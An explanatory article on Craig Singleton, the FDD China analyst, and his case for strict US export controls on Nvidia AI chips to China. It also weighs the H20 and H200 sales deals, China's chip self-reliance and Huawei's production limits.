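# Craig Singleton on chip export controls and US-China AI competition

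## Who is Craig Singleton, and what are the chip controls he defends?

Craig Singleton is an American analyst of China and a former diplomat who directs the China program at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank in Washington. He argues that the United States should use export controls to keep its advanced artificial intelligence chips out of China, enforce those controls better, and refuse to trade them away in negotiations with Beijing. Export controls are rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so.

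On a briefing call in April 2026, Singleton told Congress that the test of the controls should be how much "strategic friction" they cause Beijing and how much time they give the United States, according to FDD Action's summary in *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026). That is an easier aim to meet than stopping Chinese AI outright.

Singleton has degrees in political science from the University of Florida and in international policy from Texas A&M. He spent more than a decade in US government national security posts, mostly concerned with East Asia. His staff biography, FDD's *Craig Singleton*, calls the posts "sensitive" and gives no offices or dates. It says he briefed congressional oversight committees, the White House and others on subjects such as China's military expansion overseas and North Korea. A later profile, the 21st Century China Center's *Craig Singleton*, adds that his diplomatic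 work emphasized AI and other emerging technologies. He also teaches Chinese grand strategy at Stanford University.

An early author page, The National Interest's *Craig Singleton*, lists him as an adjunct fellow at FDD. He later became a senior fellow, then director of the China program, and then its senior director. Since February 2025 he has also been a senior advisor at a consultancy that helps businesses with economic security and industrial strategy, according to Beacon Global Strategies' *Craig Singleton*. He therefore advises companies in the same broad field in which he recommends policy to Congress.

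FDD was founded in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, and is probably best known for urging pressure on Iran. It describes itself as nonpartisan, though it tends to favour sanctions and denial on both China and Iran. Its sister organisation, FDD Action, does advocacy, because American tax law limits how much a research charity may lobby, while a separate body can press for particular bills. FDD Action's summary of the April 2026 call ends with a list of bills for Congress to advance. Singleton gave that briefing with Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, and FDD Action credits many of the arguments to "the briefers" jointly, so only the remarks that carry Singleton's name can safely be attributed to him.

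### Why a large model takes so many chips

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple multiplications and additions at once. An ordinary processor works through long, varied instructions a few at a time, which suits a spreadsheet or an operating system. A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and both training and running it mostly involve multiplying huge tables of numbers together. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that do this work, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The processing power these chips supply is usually called compute.

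A rough sum gives the scale. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token (a word or a piece of one) in the training text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. Take a model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Nvidia's H100, its leading chip when the first controls appeared, can do about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at its peak, and a training run might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 500 years, and ten thousand would need about eighteen days if the work divided perfectly.

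A model with 70 billion parameters doesn't fit on a single H100. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 140 gigabytes before training begins, while the chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Engineers therefore have to split the model across chips, which must exchange results throughout the run, and a slow connection leaves fast chips idle. This matters for the export rules because a buyer who wants to train a large model needs good links between chips as well as good chips.

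Running a finished model takes chips too. FDD Action estimates that each running copy of Mythos, a 2026 model from the American company Anthropic, needs 25 to 50 Nvidia B200 chips at roughly $35,000 each, and that the whole project may need as many as 100,000. (The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100.) At that price, the chips for one copy cost about $0.9 million to $1.75 million, and 100,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion. The summary does not attribute these figures to Singleton.

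### Licences, and the rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls and issues licences under them. It keeps a list of controlled goods, with technical thresholds and the countries to which each restriction applies. It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that need a licence for goods other buyers in their country might get without one.

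A company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies to BIS for a licence and states what the item is, who is buying it, who will use it and for what. BIS consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, and can then approve the sale, approve it with conditions, or refuse. Much depends on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can show a good reason for an exception, so a licence requirement can work as a ban. The government can also loosen the policy easily, because it can start granting licences without changing the list of controlled goods.

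US export controls can also apply to goods made abroad. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a shipment from there to China need not pass through the United States. BIS covers such cases with its foreign direct product rules, which apply US controls to certain foreign-made items produced with American technology or software.

On October 7, 2022, BIS used these powers against Chinese AI as a whole. Earlier actions had mostly targeted individual companies, such as the telecoms maker Huawei. The new rule required a licence to send China any chip with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and connections running at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its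 connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 therefore met both thresholds, and the H100 easily exceeded them.

The rule also covered the machines that make chips, because controlling finished chips does less good if China can make its own. BIS restricted equipment for Chinese factories that produced advanced processors and memory, and barred Americans from supporting those factories without a licence. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, also treats chips and chipmaking equipment together in the testimony *Protecting the Foundation*, and calls controls on them one of the most powerful tools Washington has in its technological competition with China.

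The chip controls had an obvious gap. A chip needed a licence only if it crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia could leave the processor unchanged and slow the links between chips. It did this with the A800 and H800, two models for the Chinese market whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. They were worse for very large training runs but still strong chips, and selling them was legal.

BIS closed the gap on October 17, 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 alone required a licence, and the A800 and H800 fell under the rule. It also added a test of performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) so that buyers could not assemble the same power from many smaller chips. A chip with a score of only 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. To make rerouting harder, BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries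 and to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices were. It tightened the equipment rules on the same day.

### What Singleton has told Congress

Singleton's testimony contains less about these rules than his later prominence on the subject might suggest. In February 2024 he testified about the security of communications networks before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee. His written testimony, FDD's *Securing Communications Networks from Foreign Adversaries* (2024), is mainly about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking campaign against American infrastructure, and about Chinese companies' influence over telecoms standards. Export controls come up in connection with Tiandy, a Chinese surveillance company that BIS put on the Entity List in 2022. Singleton complained that Tiandy's products were still on sale in the United States, which an export control could not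 have stopped because it governs what leaves the country.

The main item is his testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security on March 5, 2025. The written text, FDD's *Countering Threats Posed by the Chinese Communist Party to U.S. National Security* (2025), credits contributions from three other people, including his colleague Jack Burnham. In it Singleton describes a Chinese strategy with three phases. China first penetrates American networks through hacking campaigns such as Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon. It then prepositions itself at choke points by making American ports, power grids and vehicles depend on Chinese cranes, batteries and sensors that it could disable or withhold in a crisis. Even the suspicion of sabotage, he argues, might make American officials hesitate. Finally, China profits from the sales and can spend the money on its armed forces.

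He supports the claim of dependence with market shares, such as DJI's 90 percent of the world drone market and CATL's 38 percent of the battery market. The claim about profit is harder to establish this way. Large revenues and state subsidies make it plausible that export earnings help pay for Chinese military modernisation, but don't prove that they do.

Singleton's account depends on military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces. He says it carries discoveries from universities and nominally private companies straight into the defence sector. This matters for chip licences because a licensing officer wants to know who will use a chip and for what, and a civilian buyer's assurances are worth little if any Chinese company may have to share its technology with the army. In the 2024 testimony Singleton pointed to China's National Intelligence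 Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. The law is good evidence that the state can demand help, but he did not try to show in the testimony how often a particular company's computers are used for military work.

The three phases concern what China sends into the United States, while chip controls restrict American sales to China. Singleton connects the two near the start of his written text, where he writes that Xi Jinping's strategy has a "glaring vulnerability" in its need for American capital and advanced technology. The text deals mostly with lidar (laser sensors that map a vehicle's surroundings), batteries, biotechnology and cameras. Those four industries are the subject of 23 of its 28 recommendations, including 11 on lidar, and none of the 28 mentions AI chips.

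Two of the five general recommendations are less relevant to chip controls than their wording suggests. One is for outbound investment screening, "enhanced export control enforcement" and targeted sanctions. Its explanation covers screening American investment in Chinese companies and sanctioning those with ties to the military or state surveillance, but it proposes no specific change to export enforcement. Another is to close "export and transshipment loopholes", which here means tracking Chinese technologies that reach their buyers through third countries. In debates about chips, closing such loopholes usually means stopping Nvidia hardware from reaching China through places like Malaysia, so the passage could be mistaken for a proposal against chip smuggling.

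Singleton went further in his spoken testimony. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record (2025), he recommended "targeted export controls" in his opening statement. When a member later asked about Huawei, he said Congress should strengthen export controls through measures like the ENFORCE Act, to cut the company off from advanced semiconductors and AI equipment. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican behind the bill, had described it earlier in the hearing as a ban on selling China military-grade AI technology. McCaul also asked the panel whether blocking such sales was a good idea and concluded that everyone agreed, but the transcript records a spoken "yes" only from two other witnesses, Michael Pillsbury and Rush Doshi, so Singleton's answer about Huawei is better evidence of his own view.

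Asked about tariffs that day, he listed "sectoral export control bans" among several forms of economic pressure that should work together to change Chinese behaviour. A penalty meant to change behaviour would normally end once the behaviour changed, which makes it negotiable. By April 2026 he was warning against letting export controls become "transactional". He may have been speaking loosely in an answer about tariffs, but using controls as leverage is in tension with keeping them out of negotiations. The committee's chairman later sent him written questions, including one on what cyber defences should accompany export controls, and had received no answer when the record went to print.

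His next Senate appearance, before the Foreign Relations Committee in October 2025, was on another subject. His testimony, printed in the hearing record *Combating the People's Republic of China's Illegal, Coercive, Aggressive, and Deceptive Behavior* (2026), begins with Chinese pressure on Taiwan and the island's thin reserves of natural gas. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on the AI race in January 2026, the witness from FDD was Matt Pottinger, chairman of its China program, who submitted his own arguments in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). There is no known testimony by Singleton devoted to AI chips, but he may have appeared on other occasions, since FDD's *Legislative Testimonies*, a list that runs to April 2026, gives titles but not witnesses. His views on the chip controls therefore have to be drawn from what he has written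 and said elsewhere.

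## Why does he oppose selling Nvidia chips to China?

Singleton's case against the sales begins with the importance of compute. "Whoever controls compute is going to control the future," he said in an August 2025 interview for NatSec Matters' *The Race to Control Global Tech*. The podcast's host works at Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy that Singleton advises. Singleton described a race in which China is sprinting and the United States is jogging. He said China has scale, subsidies and state direction, while the United States has its allies and its capacity to innovate. He does not think the United States is losing the race, but he does think it is losing time.

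In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Phillips-Robins (2025) explains how a lead in compute could be self-reinforcing. AI companies need chips to train models, serve customers and do research, and research took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. More chips lead to better products, which bring in money for more research. He adds that Chinese developers consistently name the chip shortage as their main constraint.

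Even so, "control the future" is an overstatement. On the April 2026 briefing call, Fedasiuk divided the AI race into four parts: building the best model, getting businesses and armed forces to use AI, spreading it abroad, and withstanding shocks. According to FDD Action, Huawei shipped about 800,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2025, while Nvidia shipped about five million Blackwells. Yet China gained a lot of ground abroad with far fewer chips, as its models' share of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, rose from roughly 1 percent to about 30 percent in a year.

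The value of a lead also depends on how AI progresses. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argues that the toughest controls made sense only if superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task, was close and required the best American chips. Delaying China by a few years might then have given American companies a permanent advantage. If progress levels off, the same delay gains little, while Nvidia loses the top end of a huge market to Chinese chipmakers. According to the commentary, scaling (improving models by adding data, parameters and compute) seemed to have reached its limits.

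AI progress had not plateaued. Two months later, FDD Action described Anthropic's newly unveiled Mythos, with an estimated five to ten trillion parameters, as far ahead on programming tests and able to hunt for software vulnerabilities in ways Chinese models could not match. Stronger models followed during the year. By November, the administration that had loosened the controls was calling the chips "super intelligence" hardware in a press release announcing new limits on remote access (BIS, 2026). The label is poor evidence about the technology, but it suggests that officials did not expect a plateau.

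Fast progress doesn't settle how close superintelligence is, but Singleton's argument doesn't depend on the answer. He worries about uses that don't require superintelligence, above all China's military building AI on American chips. Brookings makes a better point with GLM-5, a capable coding model that the Chinese company Zhipu built entirely on domestic chips. If Chinese companies can do that regularly, the controls deny them less than Singleton supposes.

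### How the sales policy changed

After the October 2023 rules stopped sales of the A800 and H800, Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. Its processing score is 2,368, about half the 4,800 that triggers a licence requirement, and its performance density is also low. Nvidia reduced the chip's computing power but kept its memory fast, so the H20 is weak for training large models but fairly good at running trained ones.

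In the podcast, Singleton seems to trace the H20 to what he calls the Biden administration's "AI diffusion network". But the AI Diffusion Rule, which set chip limits country by country, dates from January 2025, more than a year after Nvidia designed the H20. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that its H20 chip would need a licence after all. In July the administration reversed course as part of a trade truce with China, according to Gordon's *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (2025). Singleton's FDD colleagues Burnham and Kershner (2025) objected at once, arguing that the sales would help China's technology sector in the short term while giving its companies time to end their reliance on imports.

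In August President Trump offered to let the sales proceed if the government got 15 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of this share but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia shipped no H20s to Chinese customers in the quarter it reported that month. Chinese officials were pressing companies to stop buying the chips and asking whether they contained back doors, which Nvidia denies.

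On December 8, 2025, Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25 percent charge. A formal rule followed in January 2026, despite protests from lawmakers and former officials quoted in BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. The rule capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers and required checks against military use. Nvidia's chips would pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so the government could collect the 25 percent as a tariff.

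In July, Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had American licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, but deliveries were still negligible. The first shipments reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

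Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in its third quarter and announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them. As of December 2026, Washington still allows H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia isn't making any. Blackwell chips remain off limits, although Trump said in August 2025 that he was open to selling China a version of one.

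Phillips-Robins argued at the outset that the number of chips sold would matter more than which chip was sold. He cited an estimate that China would buy more than two million H200s in a year if nothing restrained it, which would shrink America's lead in installed AI compute from over tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. Sales of a couple of hundred thousand would leave America with a large lead. If an H200 costs about $30,000, the $2.4 billion in sales amounts to about 80,000 chips. That is at the harmless end of his range, but much of the restraint came from Beijing.

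### The "fourth best" chip

Defenders of the sales, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, called the H20 only America's fourth-best chip. Singleton answered that "even our so-called fourth best chip is still their first best option", and that it surpassed anything China was known to build.

Singleton was probably wrong about the H20's raw processing power. His colleague Burnham, in FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), puts the H200 at nearly six times the power of the H20. Phillips-Robins puts the H200 some 30 percent above Huawei's Ascend 910C. By these figures, the Huawei chip is more than four times as powerful as the H20. The two writers may measure power somewhat differently, but that probably wouldn't account for such a wide gap. The H20 did have fast memory, mature software and a maker that could deliver in volume, and Gordon still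 ranked it ahead of Chinese products. Singleton's claim is therefore more plausible as a claim about what Chinese companies would choose to buy than about what China can make.

It fits the H200 much better. Huawei doesn't expect to match that chip until late 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deliberations who said Trump allowed the sales because he had concluded that Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. A system joins many chips together, so Huawei can make up for weaker ones by using more of them and more electricity. That is a fair reply on quality, but it does less to answer the problem of quantity, because Huawei then needs more chips for the same work. Public estimates cited by Phillips-Robins put American firms' chip output in 2026 at no less than fifty times that of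 Chinese firms, adjusted for performance.

The podcast's host asked whether America would sell China its fourth-best fighter jet. Singleton offered a comparison that Matt Pottinger and others have made, which he thought held up well: nobody would have sold the Soviet Union nuclear missiles on the ground that it would otherwise build its own. AI chips, unlike nuclear missiles, also have civilian uses, such as running a shopping site, so the comparison depends on his further claim that the chips reach China's military. He said there was plenty of evidence for this but gave no examples at that point. Burnham's brief also says that components from Nvidia and other American firms have contributed to China's military AI programme.

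### Chips that other buyers could have had

Singleton also argues that Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, so each one it ships to China means one fewer for American and allied developers. Nvidia publicly denied this in September 2025, saying that H20 sales did not reduce its supply of other products.

The denial is believable for H20s that Nvidia had already built, because American customers who could buy better chips had little use for them. It is harder to believe over a year or more, because AI chips compete for TSMC's production lines and for high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory they need to work at full speed, and manufacturers can shift some of that capacity to other products. American companies also do buy the H200.

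Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, came close to conceding the point in November 2026. She said the end of H200 sales would not hurt total revenue because customers were already waiting for newer chips such as Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia can't simply replace each H200 with a Vera Rubin chip, since TSMC makes them on different processes. Still, the backlog means that Nvidia's sales are limited by its supply of chips rather than by demand.

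Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to write the scarcity argument into law in 2025. His GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority in purchasing advanced chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove the act from that year's defence bill.

### A price on security

Singleton objected to the 15 percent deal for a different reason. He said it "monetizes risk" by turning an export control into a toll and signaling to Beijing and the chip industry that China can get advanced compute for the right price. He also doubted that it was legal. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Singleton pointed out that nobody had produced a legal determination that the arrangement was allowed. Export Compliance Daily's *US-Nvidia Chip Revenue-Sharing Deal Is 'as Clear as Mud,' Former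 Official Says* (2025) quotes him calling the deal "as clear as mud". Nvidia also warned investors that a government claim on its revenue could lead to lawsuits.

The objection is that a payment to the US Treasury doesn't make a dangerous chip any safer in Chinese hands, and if the chip isn't dangerous, the government has no security reason to restrict it. The payment is also small by the standards of national defence, at $600 million (25 percent of $2.4 billion).

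Supporters of the deals can reply that some sales are less dangerous than others. A charge makes the chips more expensive, and officials can still control how many are sold and to whom. Kress argued that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies. Their case would be more persuasive if the percentage were visibly connected to risk. It rose from 15 to 25 percent as the chip became several times more powerful, and nobody has explained why those were the right numbers.

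Phillips-Robins adds that the deal could also hurt Washington's cooperation with other governments. For years, Washington has asked Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up business in China for the sake of shared security. Those governments may wonder why they should continue while Washington takes a cut of Nvidia's sales there.

### Would China become dependent on Nvidia?

The most ambitious argument for selling is that it would keep China dependent on Nvidia. Chinese developers would keep using CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and would find it expensive to switch to Huawei. Nvidia would also take customers from Chinese chipmakers, who would lose the revenue and feedback they need to improve.

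Singleton replied in *China Won't Get Addicted to America's Chips* (2025), a letter to the Wall Street Journal that September. He argued that the Communist Party wants technology it can control, and that the state decides who may sell in China through licences and procurement rules that it can revoke. As evidence, he noted that Washington licensed sales of the H20, but Beijing told companies to prioritise domestic chips. He added that companies might stockpile while they could, as they had with the A800 and H800, but that policy would not change direction. He says elsewhere that China's drive for self-reliance began before the American controls.

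He also thinks CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, would work against the United States. Chips with full Nvidia support would give Chinese engineers stable systems to learn on and speed up the switch to domestic ones. Beijing could then shut Nvidia out whenever it liked.

The H200 has since provided a test. Lutnick testified in 2026 that no sales had gone through and that Chinese policy was an impediment, according to a May article in The Washington Times by Phil Kerpen, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment. Kerpen wants the sales to go ahead, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate China's reluctance. Beijing went on refusing most deliveries until Nvidia gave up, which supports his account. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher whom Technopolis News cites, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia.

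This is good evidence for Singleton's view of the Chinese state, because a government that turns away chips its own companies want is not becoming dependent on Nvidia. But Alibaba and Tencent reportedly lobbied for the H200, and Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips that the United States bans from export to China. Chinese labs therefore still depend on Nvidia, and some may have cared less about the H200 because they had access to better chips.

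Beijing's refusals complicate Singleton's argument, because if China won't take the chips, permission to sell them gives away less than he feared. He would presumably point to the stockpiling he described in the letter, in which China takes what it needs for now and refuses the chips later. The August deliveries, which Beijing rationed company by company, look a bit like that.

### Does Nvidia need the money for research?

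Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion opportunity that year if his company could offer competitive products there. Kerpen argues that American firms need the largest possible market to pay for the next generation of chips, which costs billions to develop before anyone buys one. He says Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95 percent in 2022 to zero in 2025.

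Singleton told the podcast that Nvidia was driven mainly by profit, and that it was odd for a company worth $4 trillion to complain that export controls had stunted it. The profit motive doesn't make Nvidia's argument wrong, but the company's accounts suggest it isn't short of money for research. In the quarter when it shipped no H20s to Chinese customers, it made a profit of $26.4 billion after paying for its research, 59 percent more than a year earlier.

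A more careful version of Nvidia's argument is about the long term. Its revenue in that quarter was $46.7 billion, so another $50 billion a year would have increased its sales by about 25 percent. A protected Huawei might also use its home market to become a serious competitor elsewhere. And Nvidia may depend on China more than its Chinese sales figures suggest. Critics say as much as 20 percent of its revenue comes from China-linked demand, some of it through Southeast Asia. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November rules on overseas data centres to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. Nvidia can probably afford that while demand exceeds supply, but Singleton's answer would be weaker if the AI boom faded.

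### Controls as a bargaining chip

In April 2026, shortly before Trump was due to visit Beijing, Singleton warned that export controls that become "transactional" turn a lasting strategic advantage into a "short-term diplomatic giveaway". He called this "an exercise in superpower suicide".

Phillips-Robins saw some merit in having Commerce hold back each H200 licence until Beijing made a concession on something else, such as shipments of rare earths, the metals that American carmakers need for magnets. Singleton acknowledged in the podcast that Beijing could restrict those supplies whenever it wanted, and had already forced the White House to look for a way out. A country under that kind of pressure will find it hard to avoid bargaining with its own best leverage. He would reply that chips make a poor trade, because the United States can't take back chips it has delivered, while China can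 cut off rare earths again next year.

Trump won a truce from Xi in October 2025 without offering chips, then approved H200 sales six weeks later and apparently got nothing in return. Singleton had made the same complaint about the H20 that August, when he said Washington was giving up leverage "in exchange for seemingly nothing".

The briefers proposed putting the controls in statute. BIS can loosen its own rules, and a president can waive or reinterpret them before a summit. An act of Congress would be harder to trade away and would give chip companies rules they could rely on for longer. Fedasiuk argued that it would strengthen American negotiators by setting minimum controls they could not bargain away. A fixed rule has drawbacks in a field where the best chip changes every year or two, and it removes concessions a president might want to offer. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*,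 Todd Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to leave chip controls out of the annual defence bill to avoid harming the industry.

Congress seems likely to ignore him. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks sponsors in the Senate, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and cover Chinese companies' remote access to chips in data centres abroad. FDD Action lists the bill among its priorities, but Singleton himself has made no known statement on it.

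The bill would do only part of what he wants. The H200 could still go to China under licence unless Congress objected in time. Congress has a similar power over arms sales but a weak record of stopping them, and presidents have vetoed its objections. The firm ban covers only chips that Washington already refuses to sell to China, so it would mainly stop a president from later allowing Blackwell sales.

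Banks got the act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July 2026, along with two other chip measures, and Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the measures on December 3, the last of the lawmakers who needed to do so. Huang, back in his job after a spy scandal had briefly forced him out, told Scott's committee the same day that he supported Banks's bill. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the earlier one. As of December 4, negotiators had not published the final defence bill, so the ban was not yet law.

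## Do the controls slow China's AI, or speed up its self-reliance?

Singleton said on the April 2026 briefing call that Congress should not expect export controls to be perfect, but should ask whether they create "strategic friction for Beijing and strategic time for the U.S.", as FDD Action quotes him. He didn't define either term. Friction presumably means Chinese companies pay more, wait longer or settle for worse chips. Time presumably means American companies reach each new level of AI early enough to benefit from the lead.

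It would support Singleton's view if Chinese labs postponed models for lack of chips, Chinese chips stayed well behind Nvidia's, or the gap in total compute grew. It would count against him if Chinese models came out as early as they would have without the controls, or if the controls spurred China's chip industry to catch up sooner. In that last case, the United States would have gained a few years but lost its later lead.

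Singleton's test, as he stated it, is easy to pass because almost any restriction causes some friction. The two briefers counted even smuggling as evidence that the controls work, because China would not need a black market if it could buy openly. That is true, but if smugglers could deliver all the chips Chinese labs wanted at a small markup, the controls would achieve very little. A more useful test would include amounts, such as the size of the markup or the months of delay, and Singleton gave none.

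### The origins and pace of self-reliance

Some critics say the controls caused China's push to replace foreign technology. The briefers answered that Xi Jinping's drive for self-reliance predates nearly all the controls, and the dates mostly support this. China's government published a plan for a national chip industry in June 2014 and set up an investment fund for it that September. An American industry estimate cited by The Cipher Brief, a security news site, puts Chinese state support for chips at well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030. The Made in China 2025 plan, from May 2015, aimed for China to make 70 percent of its core components and basic materials within ten years. An official AI strategy followed in 2017. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, began producing fairly advanced "7-nanometre" chips in July 2021, 15 months before the October 2022 rules, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei,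 Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the think tank CSIS.

One well-known policy, the "3-5-2" order of 2019, fits the argument less well. In it, the Communist Party's Central Office told government agencies and many state-owned companies to get rid of foreign technology within three years. Washington had cut the telecoms maker ZTE off from American parts for several months in 2018, and it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, so American pressure was probably already part of the reason for the order.

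These dates show that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls, but they don't show how fast it would have moved without them. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 research note, argues that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" the drive, and a policy that began in 2014 could have sped up in 2022.

Beijing had long wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but the companies generally preferred Nvidia's, which were better and easier to program. Once Washington showed that it could cut off the supply, they also had a commercial reason to support Huawei. In early 2025, overall investment in Chinese chips dipped slightly, but spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent, according to The Cipher Brief.

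More effort doesn't always bring faster progress, though, because the controls also take away things that the effort needs. In 2020 Huawei had a 7-nanometre AI chip ready for TSMC to manufacture, and the 3-5-2 order was set to bring it plenty of customers. Then the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei couldn't meet the demand, which set back China's self-reliance, and CSIS concludes that Nvidia benefited.

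Rhodium Group thinks it is too early to call the controls a failure. It also doubts that loosening them would end China's drive for self-reliance. If Washington allows Nvidia to sell better chips whenever Huawei improves, Chinese companies can get better Nvidia chips by helping Huawei.

The critics are therefore probably right that the controls sped up China's effort to become self-reliant, and Singleton's chronology doesn't refute this. It is less clear that the controls sped up China's progress. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that the date might be achievable for older kinds of chip but was not credible for the advanced ones that AI needs.

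### How Huawei makes AI chips without the newest machines

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and the factory then etches the pattern into the wafer. The finest line it can print in one pass depends mainly on the wavelength of the light and on how wide an angle of light the lens can gather, which engineers call the numerical aperture:

finest line ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

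Here k is about 0.3 and reflects how well the factory runs the process. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so they can print lines about 40 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and can print lines about 12 nanometres wide. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China.

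The finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are about 20 nanometres wide. (The "7" is the name of a generation, not a measurement.) That is too fine for SMIC to print in one pass, so it builds up the pattern in several, a technique called multi-patterning. In its simplest form, the factory prints every other line, shifts the mask slightly, and prints the lines in between. Each pass takes machine time and has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, so each extra pass adds another chance to ruin the chip.

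The losses are large. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of the processor dies that go into Huawei's Ascend chips, and a source told it that only about 20 percent work fully. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs two of these dies, which have to be packaged together with high-bandwidth memory, and about a quarter of the chips fail at that stage:

80 dies × 20% = 16 good dies = 8 pairs

8 pairs × 75% = 6 finished chips

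A perfect process would yield 40. These rates date from around the start of 2025 and may well have improved since. FDD Action gives the same 20 percent as a yield "relative to" TSMC's, a slightly different measure.

On the briefing call, Fedasiuk said China needs memory, packaging and processor dies to make AI chips in quantity. The Chinese company CXMT was trying to produce a high-end form of HBM3, the type of memory in Nvidia's H100, by the end of 2026. SMIC was making progress on packaging. Fedasiuk thought Congress had little direct influence over memory or packaging and should concentrate on lithography.

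That may be right about what Chinese companies make for themselves, but Washington had some influence over the memory they imported. It banned sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. But the plan had leaked in August, and by the time the ban took effect Huawei had stockpiled at least a year's supply, mostly from Samsung, according to CSIS's industry sources.

### How large is the gap in compute?

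The briefing's figures for 2025 were about 800,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs and about five million Nvidia Blackwells. The Huawei figure is plausible but towards the high end. Rhodium Group reports that US government sources put Huawei's capacity for the year at 200,000 Ascend chips, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more by including dies TSMC had made.

Huawei used shell companies to get more than two million of those dies from TSMC, according to government officials who spoke to CSIS. That is enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after packaging losses. The stockpile could account for most of the 800,000, which would make that figure a poor guide to what China can manufacture. Once Huawei has used up the TSMC dies, it will depend on SMIC.

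The Nvidia figure looks low, since Rhodium Group counted more than 3.6 million Blackwells by July 2025. However, the two figures may not be comparable, because each Blackwell chip contains two large dies and Nvidia has sometimes counted it as two processors.

Nvidia's published specifications give a B200 about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Huawei's give the 910C about 800 trillion:

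Nvidia: 5 million × 2,250 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²² operations a second

Huawei: 800,000 × 800 trillion ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second

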